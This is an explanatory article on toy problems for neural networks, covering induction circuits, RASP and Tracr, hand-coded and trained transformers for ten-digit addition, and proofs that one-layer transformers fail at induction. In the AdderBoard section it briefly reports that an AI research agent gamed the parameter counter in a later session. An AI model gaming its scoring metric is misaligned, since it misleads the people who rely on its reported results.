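# Toy problems and the constraints of neural network architectures: what is easy or hard to implement, and why

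## Toy problems, the parts of a network, and three meanings of "can do"

A toy problem is a small task with a known rule and computer-generated data, which researchers design to test one behaviour of a neural network. Examples include copying a string and deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A few lines of ordinary code can do either task, but researchers give them to networks because they know the rule exactly and can generate as much data as they like. A network's success or failure is then evidence about its architecture. The architecture is the fixed plan of the network's operations and how they connect, as distinct from the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

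In one toy problem, a network is given the sequence A B C A and must continue it with B. The rule is to find the earlier occurrence of the current letter and give the letter that followed it. The letters are drawn afresh for each sequence, so the network has to get the answer from the sequence itself rather than from anything it memorised in training. Which parts of a network could carry out this rule?

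Tests of this kind are older than today's language models. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) tested a network with an external memory on copying and on associative recall, in which the network reads a list of items, sees one of them again and has to produce the item that followed it in the list. Many variants have appeared since, often with several names for the same task. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 of these variants and tested 24 architectures on them.

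### One rule for every length

An input of only four letters makes a poor test. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) defines a task as a family of problems f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each input size n, with a single finite description that covers them all. For example, the description "output 1 if every bit is 1" works for 8 bits or for 8 million.

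The definition is meant to exclude lookup tables. An alphabet of four letters gives 4⁴ = 256 possible inputs of length 4, and even a small network can store an answer for each. At length 32 there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. No network of fixed size can hold such a table at every n, so one that keeps giving right answers as n grows must be computing the rule or something close to it. A high score at a single small n is therefore weak evidence that a network computes the rule, and how accuracy changes with n is better evidence. Small inputs can also appear in both the training and test sets, as Altabaa and colleagues note for strings of 8 bits, of which there are only 256.

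### The parts

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, takes its input as tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary (here, letters). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position which every layer reads from and adds to. The idea entered the field with Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), according to the course notes of the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. One layer then amounts to two additions, as *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on Anthropic's work, lays out:

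x′ = x + (the sum of the outputs of all attention heads, given x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction.

An attention head is the only part that moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position i, three learned matrices produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them vectors. At position t the head compares its query with the keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

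aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in a key, aₜᵢ is the weight that position t gives to position i, and oₜ is the head's output. Both sums run only over positions up to and including t. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents a model trained to predict the next token from using that token to make the prediction.

Suppose the learned matrices give a scaled score of 5 wherever the letter at position i equals the letter at position t, and 0 elsewhere. In A B C A, the last position matches position 1 and itself. Since e⁵ is about 148, these two positions get a weight of roughly 0.497 each, and B and C get 0.003 each. The output is almost entirely an even blend of two values that both represent A. The head has retrieved the letter at the earlier A's position, but the task requires the letter after it, which is B.

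We can fix this by having each position's key hold the letter from the position before it. Position 2, whose value is B, would then match the query A and get a weight of about 0.98. A head in an earlier layer can put the preceding letter into each key by attending one step back. Researchers call this two-step pattern induction.

To attend "one step back", a head needs information about token order, which the attention formula does not contain. If the earlier tokens are shuffled, their scores are shuffled with them and the sum stays the same. Transformers therefore use a position encoding. Some schemes add a position-dependent vector to each embedding, and others add a bias for distance directly to the score. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. The encoding can also be left out, because the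 causal mask itself provides some information about order. For example, position 3 averages over three tokens and position 4 over four.

The other half of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The same MLP runs separately at every position, without access to the rest of the sequence, so a network made only of MLPs can't do the opening task. The final A in A B C A and the final A in A C B A start as the same vector and therefore produce the same output, but the correct answers are B and C respectively.

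All heads in a layer receive the same input, so only later layers can use their results. The number of layers thus limits how many dependent steps a transformer can take before it has to answer, and induction already needs two.

A recurrent network works on another plan. It reads the tokens in order and keeps only a state of fixed size, which each new token updates. In the older designs, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), the update is a nonlinear function of the previous state. Linear recurrent networks and state-space models make it linear, and Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, write the basic form as

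Zᵢ = Aᵢ Zᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ Xᵢ

Yᵢ = Cᵢ Zᵢ + Dᵢ Xᵢ

where X is the input, Z the state, Y the output, and the four matrices may depend on the current input.

When a recurrent network reaches the second A in the sequence A B C A, it cannot look back at the B. Its state must already record that B followed A, along with every other pair that might have been needed instead. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the input. However, the number of query-key comparisons it makes grows with the square of the input's length, while a recurrent network's computation grows linearly.

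### Representable, learnable, length-generalising

A claim that transformers "can do" the opening task may mean any of three things, and much confusion in the literature comes from switching between them.

A task is representable by an architecture of a given size if some setting of the weights gives the right answer on every input at every length. Writing down such weights proves that a task is representable, but proving that it isn't requires an argument that covers all possible settings. The exact assumptions matter, because some theorems allow the precision of the network's numbers to grow slowly with n and others do not.

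A task is learnable if ordinary training on a feasible amount of data, starting from random weights, finds weights that also solve new inputs of the same lengths as those in the training set. Altabaa and colleagues tested this by training one transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 256, on problem sizes from 8 to 256. They used between 256 and 65,536 examples and repeated each run with five random seeds. They counted a size as solved if at least one seed, at any amount of data, scored 90% or more after a correction for guessing. This rule is lenient, because training that succeeds only one time in five still passes.

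A trained network is length-generalising if it also solves inputs longer than any in its training data. Altabaa and colleagues test this by training on sizes up to 32 and requiring a single trained model to stay above 90% at every tested size up to 256.

That an architecture can represent a solution does not imply that training will find it, or that the trained network will generalise to longer inputs. Training follows one path through the space of possible weights, and that path need not pass through a setting that solves the task. Length generalisation can fail because a network that follows the rule at all lengths and one that follows it only up to length 32 fit training data up to length 32 equally well. Which of them training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training to favour some solutions over others that fit the same data.

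Learning a task at the trained lengths does not guarantee length generalisation either. The LSTM that Graves, Wayne and Danihelka trained to copy sequences of 1 to 20 vectors became almost perfect within that range but degraded rapidly beyond it. Their network with external memory, trained on the same data, copied sequences of 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120, its main error was duplicating one vector, which delayed every later vector by one step.

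There may be a very large gap between what weights can express and what training can reach. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps, with weights set by hand, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof by Kraus and colleagues that, with a finite alphabet and standard position encodings, the problems such a transformer can learn in a way that generalises to longer inputs all lie in TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve.

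Results like this one depend on how learning is defined. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) calls a language (a set of strings) learnable if an idealised procedure, which prefers simpler and smaller transformers, returns one transformer that works at every length once the training length is large enough. Nobody trains networks that way, so a positive theorem of this kind is encouraging but does not establish what networks learn in practice.

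### What a success shows, and what a failure shows

If a trained network solves a toy problem, then suitable weights exist and training can find them, at least for the sizes tested. But Zuhri and colleagues warn that success on one task does not establish success across the broader capability it stands for. For example, the same architecture may score differently on copying a whole string, copying it backwards, and copying it while skipping distractors.

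Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In the majority task, where the network outputs 1 if at least half the bits are 1, the constant answer "1" is right 64% of the time at n = 8, because ties count as 1. Altabaa and colleagues therefore report (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the score of the best constant answer, so that always giving that answer scores zero. Subtler shortcuts require more elaborate controls. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, gave networks a table of key-value pairs and asked for the value of a given key. After training, they reshuffled which value went with which key and scored the networks on the old values. A network that retrieves values by key has to fail this test, since it should return the new value, while a network that has only learned which values tend to stand out can still pass.

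We can conclude much less from a failure. By itself, it shows only that one training recipe, with its data, settings and seeds, did not find a solution. We have to rule out several other explanations before attributing the failure to the architecture.

Too little data is the least interesting of them. In runs by Altabaa and colleagues, networks failed to compute the logical AND of a few bits at given addresses beyond sizes of 16 to 64, but the task looked learnable with more examples.

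The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, has misled people more seriously. Earlier work had concluded that the newer recurrent networks could perform associative recall only if their state was about as large as the sequence was long. Okpekpe and Orvieto reran the comparison with more than 3,000 training runs. They found that attention worked across a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba, a state-space model, had near-zero accuracy at most rates and near-perfect accuracy in a narrow range. The earlier study's grid of rates could miss that range. With a finer grid, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its hidden size.

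This caveat applies to the newest comparisons too. Altabaa and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.001, for every model they trained from scratch. Zuhri and colleagues tried three, each ten times the last, so they could have missed a narrow range of workable rates between two of them. Tuning doesn't fix every failure, though. When Boesch and Wee swept the learning rate for two recurrent designs without their usual short convolution (an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens), one rose from 0.518 to 0.870 on a recall task, while the other never exceeded 0.172.

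Whether a network learns a task tends to depend on the seed and the training signal together. Boesch and Wee asked a small recurrent network to retrieve one of 4 pairs after a long stretch of distractors, and it scored 0.021, which is chance. The score rose to 1.000 when they changed only the training, using a curriculum (a planned choice of training examples) built around the distance between the table of pairs and the question. Over ten seeds, the curriculum produced a solution seven times, while a version with more labelled answers per example and no curriculum produced one once. A researcher who ran three seeds without the curriculum could easily have seen three failures and reported a limit of recurrent memory. These results are preliminary, come from very small models and have not been peer reviewed, but one success on an unchanged architecture is enough to show that the architecture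 can do the task.

Labelling more of the answer did help on another task, which was to read a list of a graph's edges and say whether a particular edge was among them. Transformers failed to learn this when Altabaa and colleagues labelled only the final answer. With a label on every edge, the same kind of network solved every size but one. The extra labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the new version also put the question before the list, which let the network check each edge as it came. Either way, a transformer of that size could represent the lookup even when it failed to learn it.

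Accuracy on the training examples helps to tell these cases apart. A network that fits its training set but fails on fresh inputs of the same size may need more data. One that cannot fit the training set has some other problem. On the odd-or-even task with 8 bits, Altabaa and colleagues found training accuracy between 49.7% and 59.1% after training on 65,536 examples, barely better than chance. A transformer with about three million weights has ample room to store the answers for all 256 possible inputs, so the obstacle at that size must be the search for the weights. Proving that a task is not representable requires a mathematical argument, however many training runs fail.

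### From the task to the mechanism

A score doesn't show how a network got its answers, and much of the interest in toy problems comes from looking inside the network to find out. Neel Nanda works on reverse-engineering trained networks, a field called mechanistic interpretability, and has described how he would do this.

He suggests first imagining how you would set the weights by hand, which differs a good deal from writing a program. Transformers tend to be good at parallel solutions that rely on linear algebra and make little use of nonlinear steps, so a loop with a counter is a poor first guess, even though it is natural in code. RASP, a small programming language that mimics a transformer's operations, exists partly to train intuition for such solutions.

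The next step is training. Before analysing a trained model, Nanda advises checking that the next smallest model cannot also do the task. He considers it more important to have few layers than to have narrow ones. He also warns that small choices in the set-up, such as whether a special token separates the question from the answer, can make a task much easier or harder for the network.

Reverse-engineering the network involves forming hypotheses about its algorithm and looking for evidence both for and against them. The hand-designed solution is a useful guide, but it will probably be wrong in some important way. Nanda, for example, had not expected the network he trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) to use Fourier transforms.

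The last step is to check whether the lesson holds for other random seeds, earlier points in training, different tasks or larger models. He guesses that none of the Fourier algorithm's particular mechanisms will carry over to other problems, though some of the insights and the general approach should.

Nanda is less excited by reverse-engineering algorithmic tasks in general than by some other kinds of open problem in interpretability. He values them mainly as practice, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can check a method against it. He makes an exception for toy problems that isolate something puzzling in real networks, which he thinks can be exciting but are hard to build. Such a problem has to be simple enough to analyze while still containing the puzzle.

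## Adding two numbers: solutions written by hand and solutions found by training

In early 2026, people began competing to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. By April, the smallest entry with weights set by hand had 10 parameters (individual numbers among the weights), and the smallest with weights found by training had 62. Addition thus allows an unusually direct comparison between solutions that people write and solutions that training finds. It is less clear whether the difference means that addition is hard to learn. The programming language RASP is a helpful starting point for understanding the hand-written solutions.

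### RASP and Tracr

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP so that every operation has a counterpart in a transformer. Arithmetic or logic at each position separately corresponds to the MLP. Two further operations move information between positions. "Select" compares a key from every position with a query from every position and returns a table of true and false, which corresponds to an attention pattern. "Aggregate" averages the values at the positions marked true, which corresponds to a head's output. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

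```
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, indicator(tokens == "x"))
```

Here `indices` is the list of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `indicator` turns true into 1 and false into 0. On the input x a c x, `indicator` gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, `prevs` marks that position and all earlier ones, so the averages over the marked positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each aggregate becomes a head, which must be in a later layer than anything it uses. A program therefore gives an upper bound on the number of layers and heads its task needs. Reversing a string, for example, takes two layers, one to find the length and one to fetch each token from the opposite end. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size to reverse strings, the average accuracy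 was 99.9%, compared with 23.1% with one layer.

However, a task may need fewer layers than the program written for it. The RASP program for sorting also takes two layers, but one-layer transformers reached 99.0%. They appear to have relied on the small alphabet, since one head can count how often each token occurs and the counts determine the sorted string.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that computes actual weights from programs like those of Weiss and colleagues, who had not done this. Tracr turns a program into a graph of operations and works out which values each intermediate result can take. It then converts each operation into a block of weights and arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Each intermediate result gets directions in the residual stream that nothing else uses. For the program above, the residual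 stream has 14 entries: 12 encode the input, one holds the indicator for x, and one holds the fraction.

Because Tracr lists the possible values in advance, it needs a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, even for a program that works on inputs of any length. The compiled networks also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply to the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues grant that such networks aren't necessarily realistic, but the networks are useful for testing interpretability methods against a known algorithm.

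### Aligning the digits and adding each pair

Suppose a transformer has to compute 457 + 386. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs the contest, divides the work into three parts: aligning the digits of the two numbers, adding each pair, and carrying.

An attention head can use position to pair digits with the same place value. If we pad both numbers with zeros to ten digits and put one symbol between them, the paired digits are always 11 places apart. A position encoding that repeats every 11 places gives both digits the same code, so the head can find them by matching that code. Several of the hand-coded entries use an encoding with this period. If the head gives the two digits equal weight, it returns their average, and doubling that gives their sum.

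Turning the sum into a digit requires the MLP. Leviathan (2022), in *The Art of Transformer Programming*, a booklet of transformers programmed by hand, argues that one layer of attention alone can't add two single digits and drop the carry, as in 7 + 6 → 3. Suppose one head reads the first digit and another reads the second, so the score for each possible answer is the sum of a contribution from each digit. Over all 100 pairs of digits, the scores of the correct answers have the same total as the scores of the answers that are one too high (with 9 wrapping to 0). Both totals contain the same contributions, because when one digit is fixed and the other varies, the answer takes each of the ten values once. The correct answer therefore can't have the higher score for every pair.

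An MLP gets round this with a step function. Let t be the total in a column, including any carry that enters it. With ReLU(z) defined as the larger of z and 0, the carry that leaves the column is

c = ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10)

and the digit to write is r = t − 10c. For t = 13, this gives c = 4 − 3 = 1 and r = 3. To choose the output token, the network can give each digit k the score 2kr − k², which is highest at k = r. Several of the contest's entries use a parabola like this one, because it replaces a table with a separate vector for each digit.

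### Replacing the serial carry with a weighted sum

On paper, we add 457 and 386 from right to left, carrying a 1 into the tens and another into the hundreds. In 9999999999 + 1, the carry crosses all ten columns. A network that outputs the leading digit first must compute the effect of such a carry before it outputs anything, and doing this one column at a time would require many layers.

A fixed number of RASP operations can avoid this. A blog post also called *Thinking Like Transformers* gives an addition program in a Python version of the language and traces it on 683 + 345. The column sums are 9, 12 and 8. A column that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry to its left, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. The program labels these cases "1", "0" and "<", then replaces every "<" with the nearest "1" or "0" to its right,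 all in parallel. The 12 sends a carry into the column that sums to 9, which passes it on, and the answer is 1028. The program takes six layers at any length, or five with care. It uses sums where attention computes averages, so a real transformer might need up to twice as many layers.

A weighted sum is shorter still. For 457 + 386, the tens digits sum to 13 and the units digits also sum to 13. Measured in hundreds, these columns are worth

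13/10 + 13/100 = 1.43

Since 1.43 is at least 1, a carry enters the hundreds, and the digit there is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The calculation works because 1.43 is (57 + 86) / 100. It involves no chain of carries, and attention can add all the columns at once if its weights fall tenfold from each column to the next.

A position encoding called ALiBi (attention with linear biases) can produce such weights. It lowers each attention score by a fixed slope times the distance between the two positions. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a slope of ln 10 (about 2.303) makes the weight at distance r proportional to e^(−r ln 10) = 10⁻ʳ.

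Softmax also divides the weights by their total, so a head computes an average instead of a sum. In the example, the weights 1/10 and 1/100 become 10/11 and 1/11, and the head returns 13 rather than 1.43. Fortunately, the average is enough to find the carry. Let V be the value of the k columns to the right, here 143 with k = 2. Their weighted average is

9V / (10ᵏ − 1)

which is greater than 9 exactly when V is at least 10ᵏ, or in other words when there is a carry. The same threshold therefore works for every column.

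The difficulty is precision. The weighted average over all ten columns is exactly 9 for 9999999999 + 0 and about 9.0000000009 for 9999999999 + 1, so the network has to distinguish values that differ by about one part in 10¹⁰. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold about seven significant digits, so both values would round to 9. The method works with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits.

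*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter adder built on tenfold weights. It writes the leading digit first and computes the whole sum as one number, from which it reads off the digits. Each digit's position attends back to the marker in front of its number, and the weight on that marker shrinks tenfold with each step to the right, as place value does. For normalisation, the adder uses a variant called softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

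aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

Lowering all the scores by 30 makes the exponentials tiny compared with the added 1. Each weight is therefore very close to exp(xᵢ), and the place values are almost exact powers of ten.

Once the network has multiplied each digit by its place value, a second layer averages the products over all positions. To turn this average into a sum, the network would have to multiply it by the number of positions, N, which a transformer has no easy way to do. But a head can produce roughly 1/N by giving equal weight to every position when only one of them holds a 1. The network scales its candidate digits by this factor instead, so both sides of the comparison are too small by the same factor and the best match stays the same.

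The network subtracts the digits it has already written, so the sum is always what remains to be written. For 457 + 386, the sum starts at 843, or 8.43 hundreds. To choose a digit, the network adds 0.5 to every candidate and picks the one whose result is nearest to what remains. Here 8.43 is closest to 8.5, so it writes 8. Next, 4.3 tens is closest to 4.5, so it writes 4. The remaining 3 is equally far from 2.5 and 3.5, so the last place needs a separate correction that rounds up.

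There is some evidence that training can find tenfold weights over a short range. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), replaced attention with a convolution over three neighbouring columns. The trained weights were in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, although Liu also says that this pattern is difficult to learn in practice. He estimated that perfect weights over three columns would be 99.5% accurate. That is about right for each digit of the answer, because the method fails when the two columns to the right both sum to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them, which has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. This can happen at eight places in a ten-digit sum, so only about 96% of whole sums would be right.

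### Reading the carry from the digit already written

The task becomes much easier if the network writes the units first. By the time it reaches a column, it has already written the digit for the previous one, and that digit shows whether there was a carry. We subtract the written digit from the sum of the two input digits in that column:

| Column | Digit sum | Carry in | Digit written | Sum minus digit | Carry out |
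|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 = 13 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 8 = 13 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

The digit written is the column's sum, plus the carry in, minus 10 if there is a carry out. The column's sum minus the digit written is therefore 10 or 9 if there is a carry out, and 0 or −1 otherwise. Any threshold between 0 and 9 separates the two cases. This gap of 9 stays the same however many digits the numbers have, whereas the weighted sum over ten columns had a gap of about 10⁻⁹ between its two closest cases, so 32-bit numbers are easily precise enough here.

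Each digit now takes a small, fixed amount of work. The network finds the current pair, the previous pair and the last digit written, then applies two step functions. The written answer serves as working memory, as in chain of thought. The calculation is still serial, but its steps are spread over the digits the network writes instead of over its layers.

Changing the order of the digits thus changes which algorithm is available, even with the same architecture and sums. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives programs for both orders in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP. Researchers later tested whether programs in RASP-L and its relative C-RASP predict what training finds.

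### AdderBoard

The contest, called AdderBoard, grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same prompt, asking for the smallest transformer that could learn ten-digit addition. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people soon built far smaller ones.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the checking program also tests ten edge cases, such as very long carries. The network must contain self-attention and produce its answer one token at a time. The code around it must be generic, with no carry variable and no lines that pair up digits, so that the same code could run a different task with different weights. Entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits. On the trained board, the learning algorithm must also work for other models and data.

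| Entry | Parameters | How the weights were set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first network | 6,080 | Training |
| Codex's first network | 1,644 | Training |
| Best trained entry, April 2026 | 62 | Training |
| Best hand-coded entry, April 2026 | 10 | By hand |

Both April leaders have one layer, one head and 100% accuracy on the test. There are about 10²⁰ possible pairs of inputs, so networks this small cannot be using a lookup table. But the contest tests only one size of problem, and its random sums contain few long carries. By a rough calculation, a carry passes through five or more columns in about one random sum in 40,000. A network that got all such sums wrong could still pass easily, and the test checks for long carries mainly through its ten edge cases.

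Smaller adders have appeared outside that list. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on an AI research agent, describes a 5-parameter design that also passed all 10,010. The agent produced it from the rules alone in eight minutes, for $1.05. The network has two heads, uses an encoding with a period of 11, and passes carries along only through the digits it has already written. In the next session, however, the agent gamed the parameter counter, so further records from it would need careful checking.

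At this scale, the parameter count depends heavily on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a number once however many times the network reuses it, and it doesn't count fixed position encodings. *Building a Minimal Transformer* puts the same adder at 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts, 36 without identity matrices, and 28 or fewer with further reuse. The code for a later version, *TinyAdder*, counts 9, though its description acknowledges that this pushes the rules. The investment firm Paradigm ran a similar contest with stricter rules. *About the Addition Competition* explains that Paradigm also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, which would include some of the constants AdderBoard leaves out.

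### What the small trained networks needed

Zarechnev started from another contestant's 242-parameter network and cut it to 57 parameters in twelve steps. Together, the two steps that saved the most parameters narrowed the residual stream, replaced two attention heads with one, and built the head's output matrix from fewer numbers. Weight tying, which uses the same numbers for several purposes, also helped. In the final network, one matrix of 10 numbers produces the attention values, forms the second half of the MLP, and helps to score the output digits. The network represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on a circular arc, which takes three parameters instead of twenty. The best trained entry on the April board also uses a three-parameter arc.

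The network reads and writes the units digit first. In most runs, it spent tens of thousands of training steps getting 50–70% of digits right but almost no complete sums. Its accuracy on complete sums then rose above 90% within a few thousand steps, a sudden change that researchers call grokking.

Whether this happened depended heavily on the training examples. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples rich in carries, then gradually reduced the share to zero. His earlier schedule removed these examples whenever accuracy passed a threshold, but accuracy then fell and the examples returned, over and over. About one seed in ten succeeded on a 75-parameter network with the old schedule and fewer carry-heavy examples, while all three seeds succeeded with the new schedule on an otherwise nearly identical 74-parameter network. Three seeds are too few to support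 his claim of a 100% success rate, but a method that works one time in ten would succeed three times in a row only once in a thousand tries.

How the trained network carries is less certain. The introduction to Zarechnev's write-up describes a circuit that looks ahead at the input digits, on the grounds that a one-layer network can't pass carries through its earlier outputs. But it can when the sum is written units first, because it can then read the previous digit of the sum. Zarechnev later says that training found exactly this mechanism when he forced the network to reuse its weights. The *MicroAdder* repository describes the write-up as a weekend project, not a real scientific paper, so a proper analysis of the weights would be useful.

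### Does the gap show that addition is hard to learn?

Papailiopoulos says the gap between 10 and 62 parameters exists because hand-coded networks don't have to be discoverable by training. Zarechnev similarly describes his 57 parameters as 1.43 times a "representational floor" of 36 to 40, and attributes the excess to not knowing the solution in advance. But a hand-coded network proves only that its own size is sufficient, so 36 was never a floor, and the best hand-coded entry in April had 10 parameters. Measured against that entry, the ratio is 5.7, and against the 5-parameter design it is more than 11. The excess he attributes to learning grows whenever someone finds a smaller hand-coded network, although nothing about learning has changed.

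The record for the smallest trained network has also been a poor guide to how small such a network can be. It fell from 6,080 parameters to 57 as people tried new architectures and curricula. Papailiopoulos's page still lists a sharp loss of accuracy at around 800 parameters, which several people had observed, but training has since succeeded with less than a tenth as many. Zarechnev found that sharing one set of normalisation weights failed in a network of width 6 but worked at width 5, so a method that fails at one size may still work at the next size down.

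The entries on the two boards also differ in architecture. The 10-parameter entry has a residual stream of width 2 and a position encoding with a period chosen to route the digits, while the 62-parameter entry has width 3 and a different encoding. A person who sets weights by hand can choose the constants and the ties between weights to suit one solution, and many of those choices don't add to the parameter count under the rules. Part of the apparent reduction in parameters therefore comes from building knowledge of addition into the architecture.

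Zarechnev's comparison of training schedules is better evidence of a difficulty with learning. His two networks were almost the same, so a solution existed in both cases, but the old schedule usually failed to find it. This supports the claim that the weights were hard to find, although the remedy was to change the examples rather than add parameters.

Training seems unlikely to find some solutions. The 36-parameter adder uses enormous output scores, which would probably make training unstable, and needs 64-bit numbers, which hardly anyone trains with, so its author doubts that training could feasibly find it. Leviathan also thinks training is unlikely to produce some of his hand-written programs. These obstacles don't rule out learning addition, because a model can read the carry from the written digit without extreme scores or high precision.

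A fairer test would train the 10-parameter architecture itself from many random starting points and from some close to the hand-set weights, using a carry-heavy curriculum and a well-chosen learning rate. If training returned to the solution from nearby but never reached it from a random start, the difficulty would be in finding the solution. If training moved away even from nearby, the solution would be unstable under training.

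## Looking up and copying

The adders in the previous section find digits by position, because the two digits of a pair are always 11 positions apart. Lookup by position doesn't work for A B C A, because the earlier A could be anywhere. The network has to find it by comparing tokens and then fetch the token after it. This is content-based retrieval, or lookup by key, with A as the key and B as the value.

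A network can also give the right answer without looking anything up in its input. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny". A model might continue with "Susie" because the name occurs earlier in the text, or because its weights store a link between "Granny" and "Susie". Toy problems separate the two cases by drawing new pairs for every sequence.

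### The induction circuit

To build the circuit for A B C A by hand, we give the residual stream three groups of entries: one for the token at each position, one for the token before it, and one for the answer. We also put a start marker in front of the sequence so that the first A has a token before it.

The head in the first layer attends one step back and copies the token it finds there into the predecessor entries. In the second layer, the query comes from the token entries, the keys come from the predecessor entries, and the values come from the token entries again. With a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, the last A distributes its attention like this:

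| Position | Token | Predecessor | Weight from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0.007 |

The head moves the value at position 2 into the answer entries, and the unembedding matrix turns it into the prediction B. The circuit works for any letters because it only tests whether two tokens are equal.

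The score needed to pick out the match grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Among 1,000 positions, a score of 5 would give the match only 13% of the weight, and restoring 97% takes a score of about 10.4. If a key repeats, as when the sequence contains both A B and A D, the head blends B and D unless a small bias favours recent positions.

Gonon and colleagues tested whether training produces this circuit, using vectors instead of letters. They drew each context from a Gaussian distribution and made the query a noisy, transformed copy of one context vector. The correct output was a transformed version of the vector after that one. Only its correlation with the query distinguishes the matching vector from the others, and there are no fixed pairs to memorise.

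The transformers' loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and then levelled off. During the drop, a head in an early layer began to attend one step back and a head in a later layer began to attend to the vector after the match. The same thing happened in networks of 2 to 32 layers whenever they solved the task. The circuit also transferred to other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention blocks and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that training from scratch needed.

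Gonon and colleagues also asked why training should settle on a lookup when other weights could fit the same data. They studied a simplified model with the first head fixed, in which the second head scores each context vector eₜ against the query e as eₜᵀWe, and training adjusts the matrix W. The margin is the score of the true match minus the score of another position. They proved that if gradient descent brings the loss to zero, and several technical conditions hold, W keeps growing in the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the size of W. The attention weight on the match therefore approaches 1. In some of their runs, W had not fully aligned with this direction by the end of training, and it is unclear whether longer training would have aligned it.

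### Why one layer does badly

In a one-layer transformer, each key and value depends on a single token and its position, so the key at B's position has no information about the A before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turn this into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using a puzzle about two people.

Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has a number i from 1 to k. Alice doesn't know i. She sends Bob one message, and he must work out her i-th bit from it. Since he might need any of the bits, the message must be at least k bits long.

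Now they write a sequence together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

A network that solves the induction task has to answer 0, because 0 followed the earlier "?". This is also the bit Bob wants.

Suppose a one-layer transformer can do this. The output of a head at the last position is a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of weights. Both sums split into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. Alice's part depends only on her own bits, so she can compute it and send it to Bob, who adds his. With h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits of precision, her message is a constant times hmp bits long. It must be at least k bits long, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the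 sequence length.

The argument does not extend to two layers, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions also contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can no longer compute her part alone. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows as the logarithm of the length.

The theorem does not rule out a wide one-layer network that solves the task on short inputs, but training has not produced one. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer transformers with widths of up to 2,048 on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. The networks recalled about one pair per sequence on average, and extra width didn't help.

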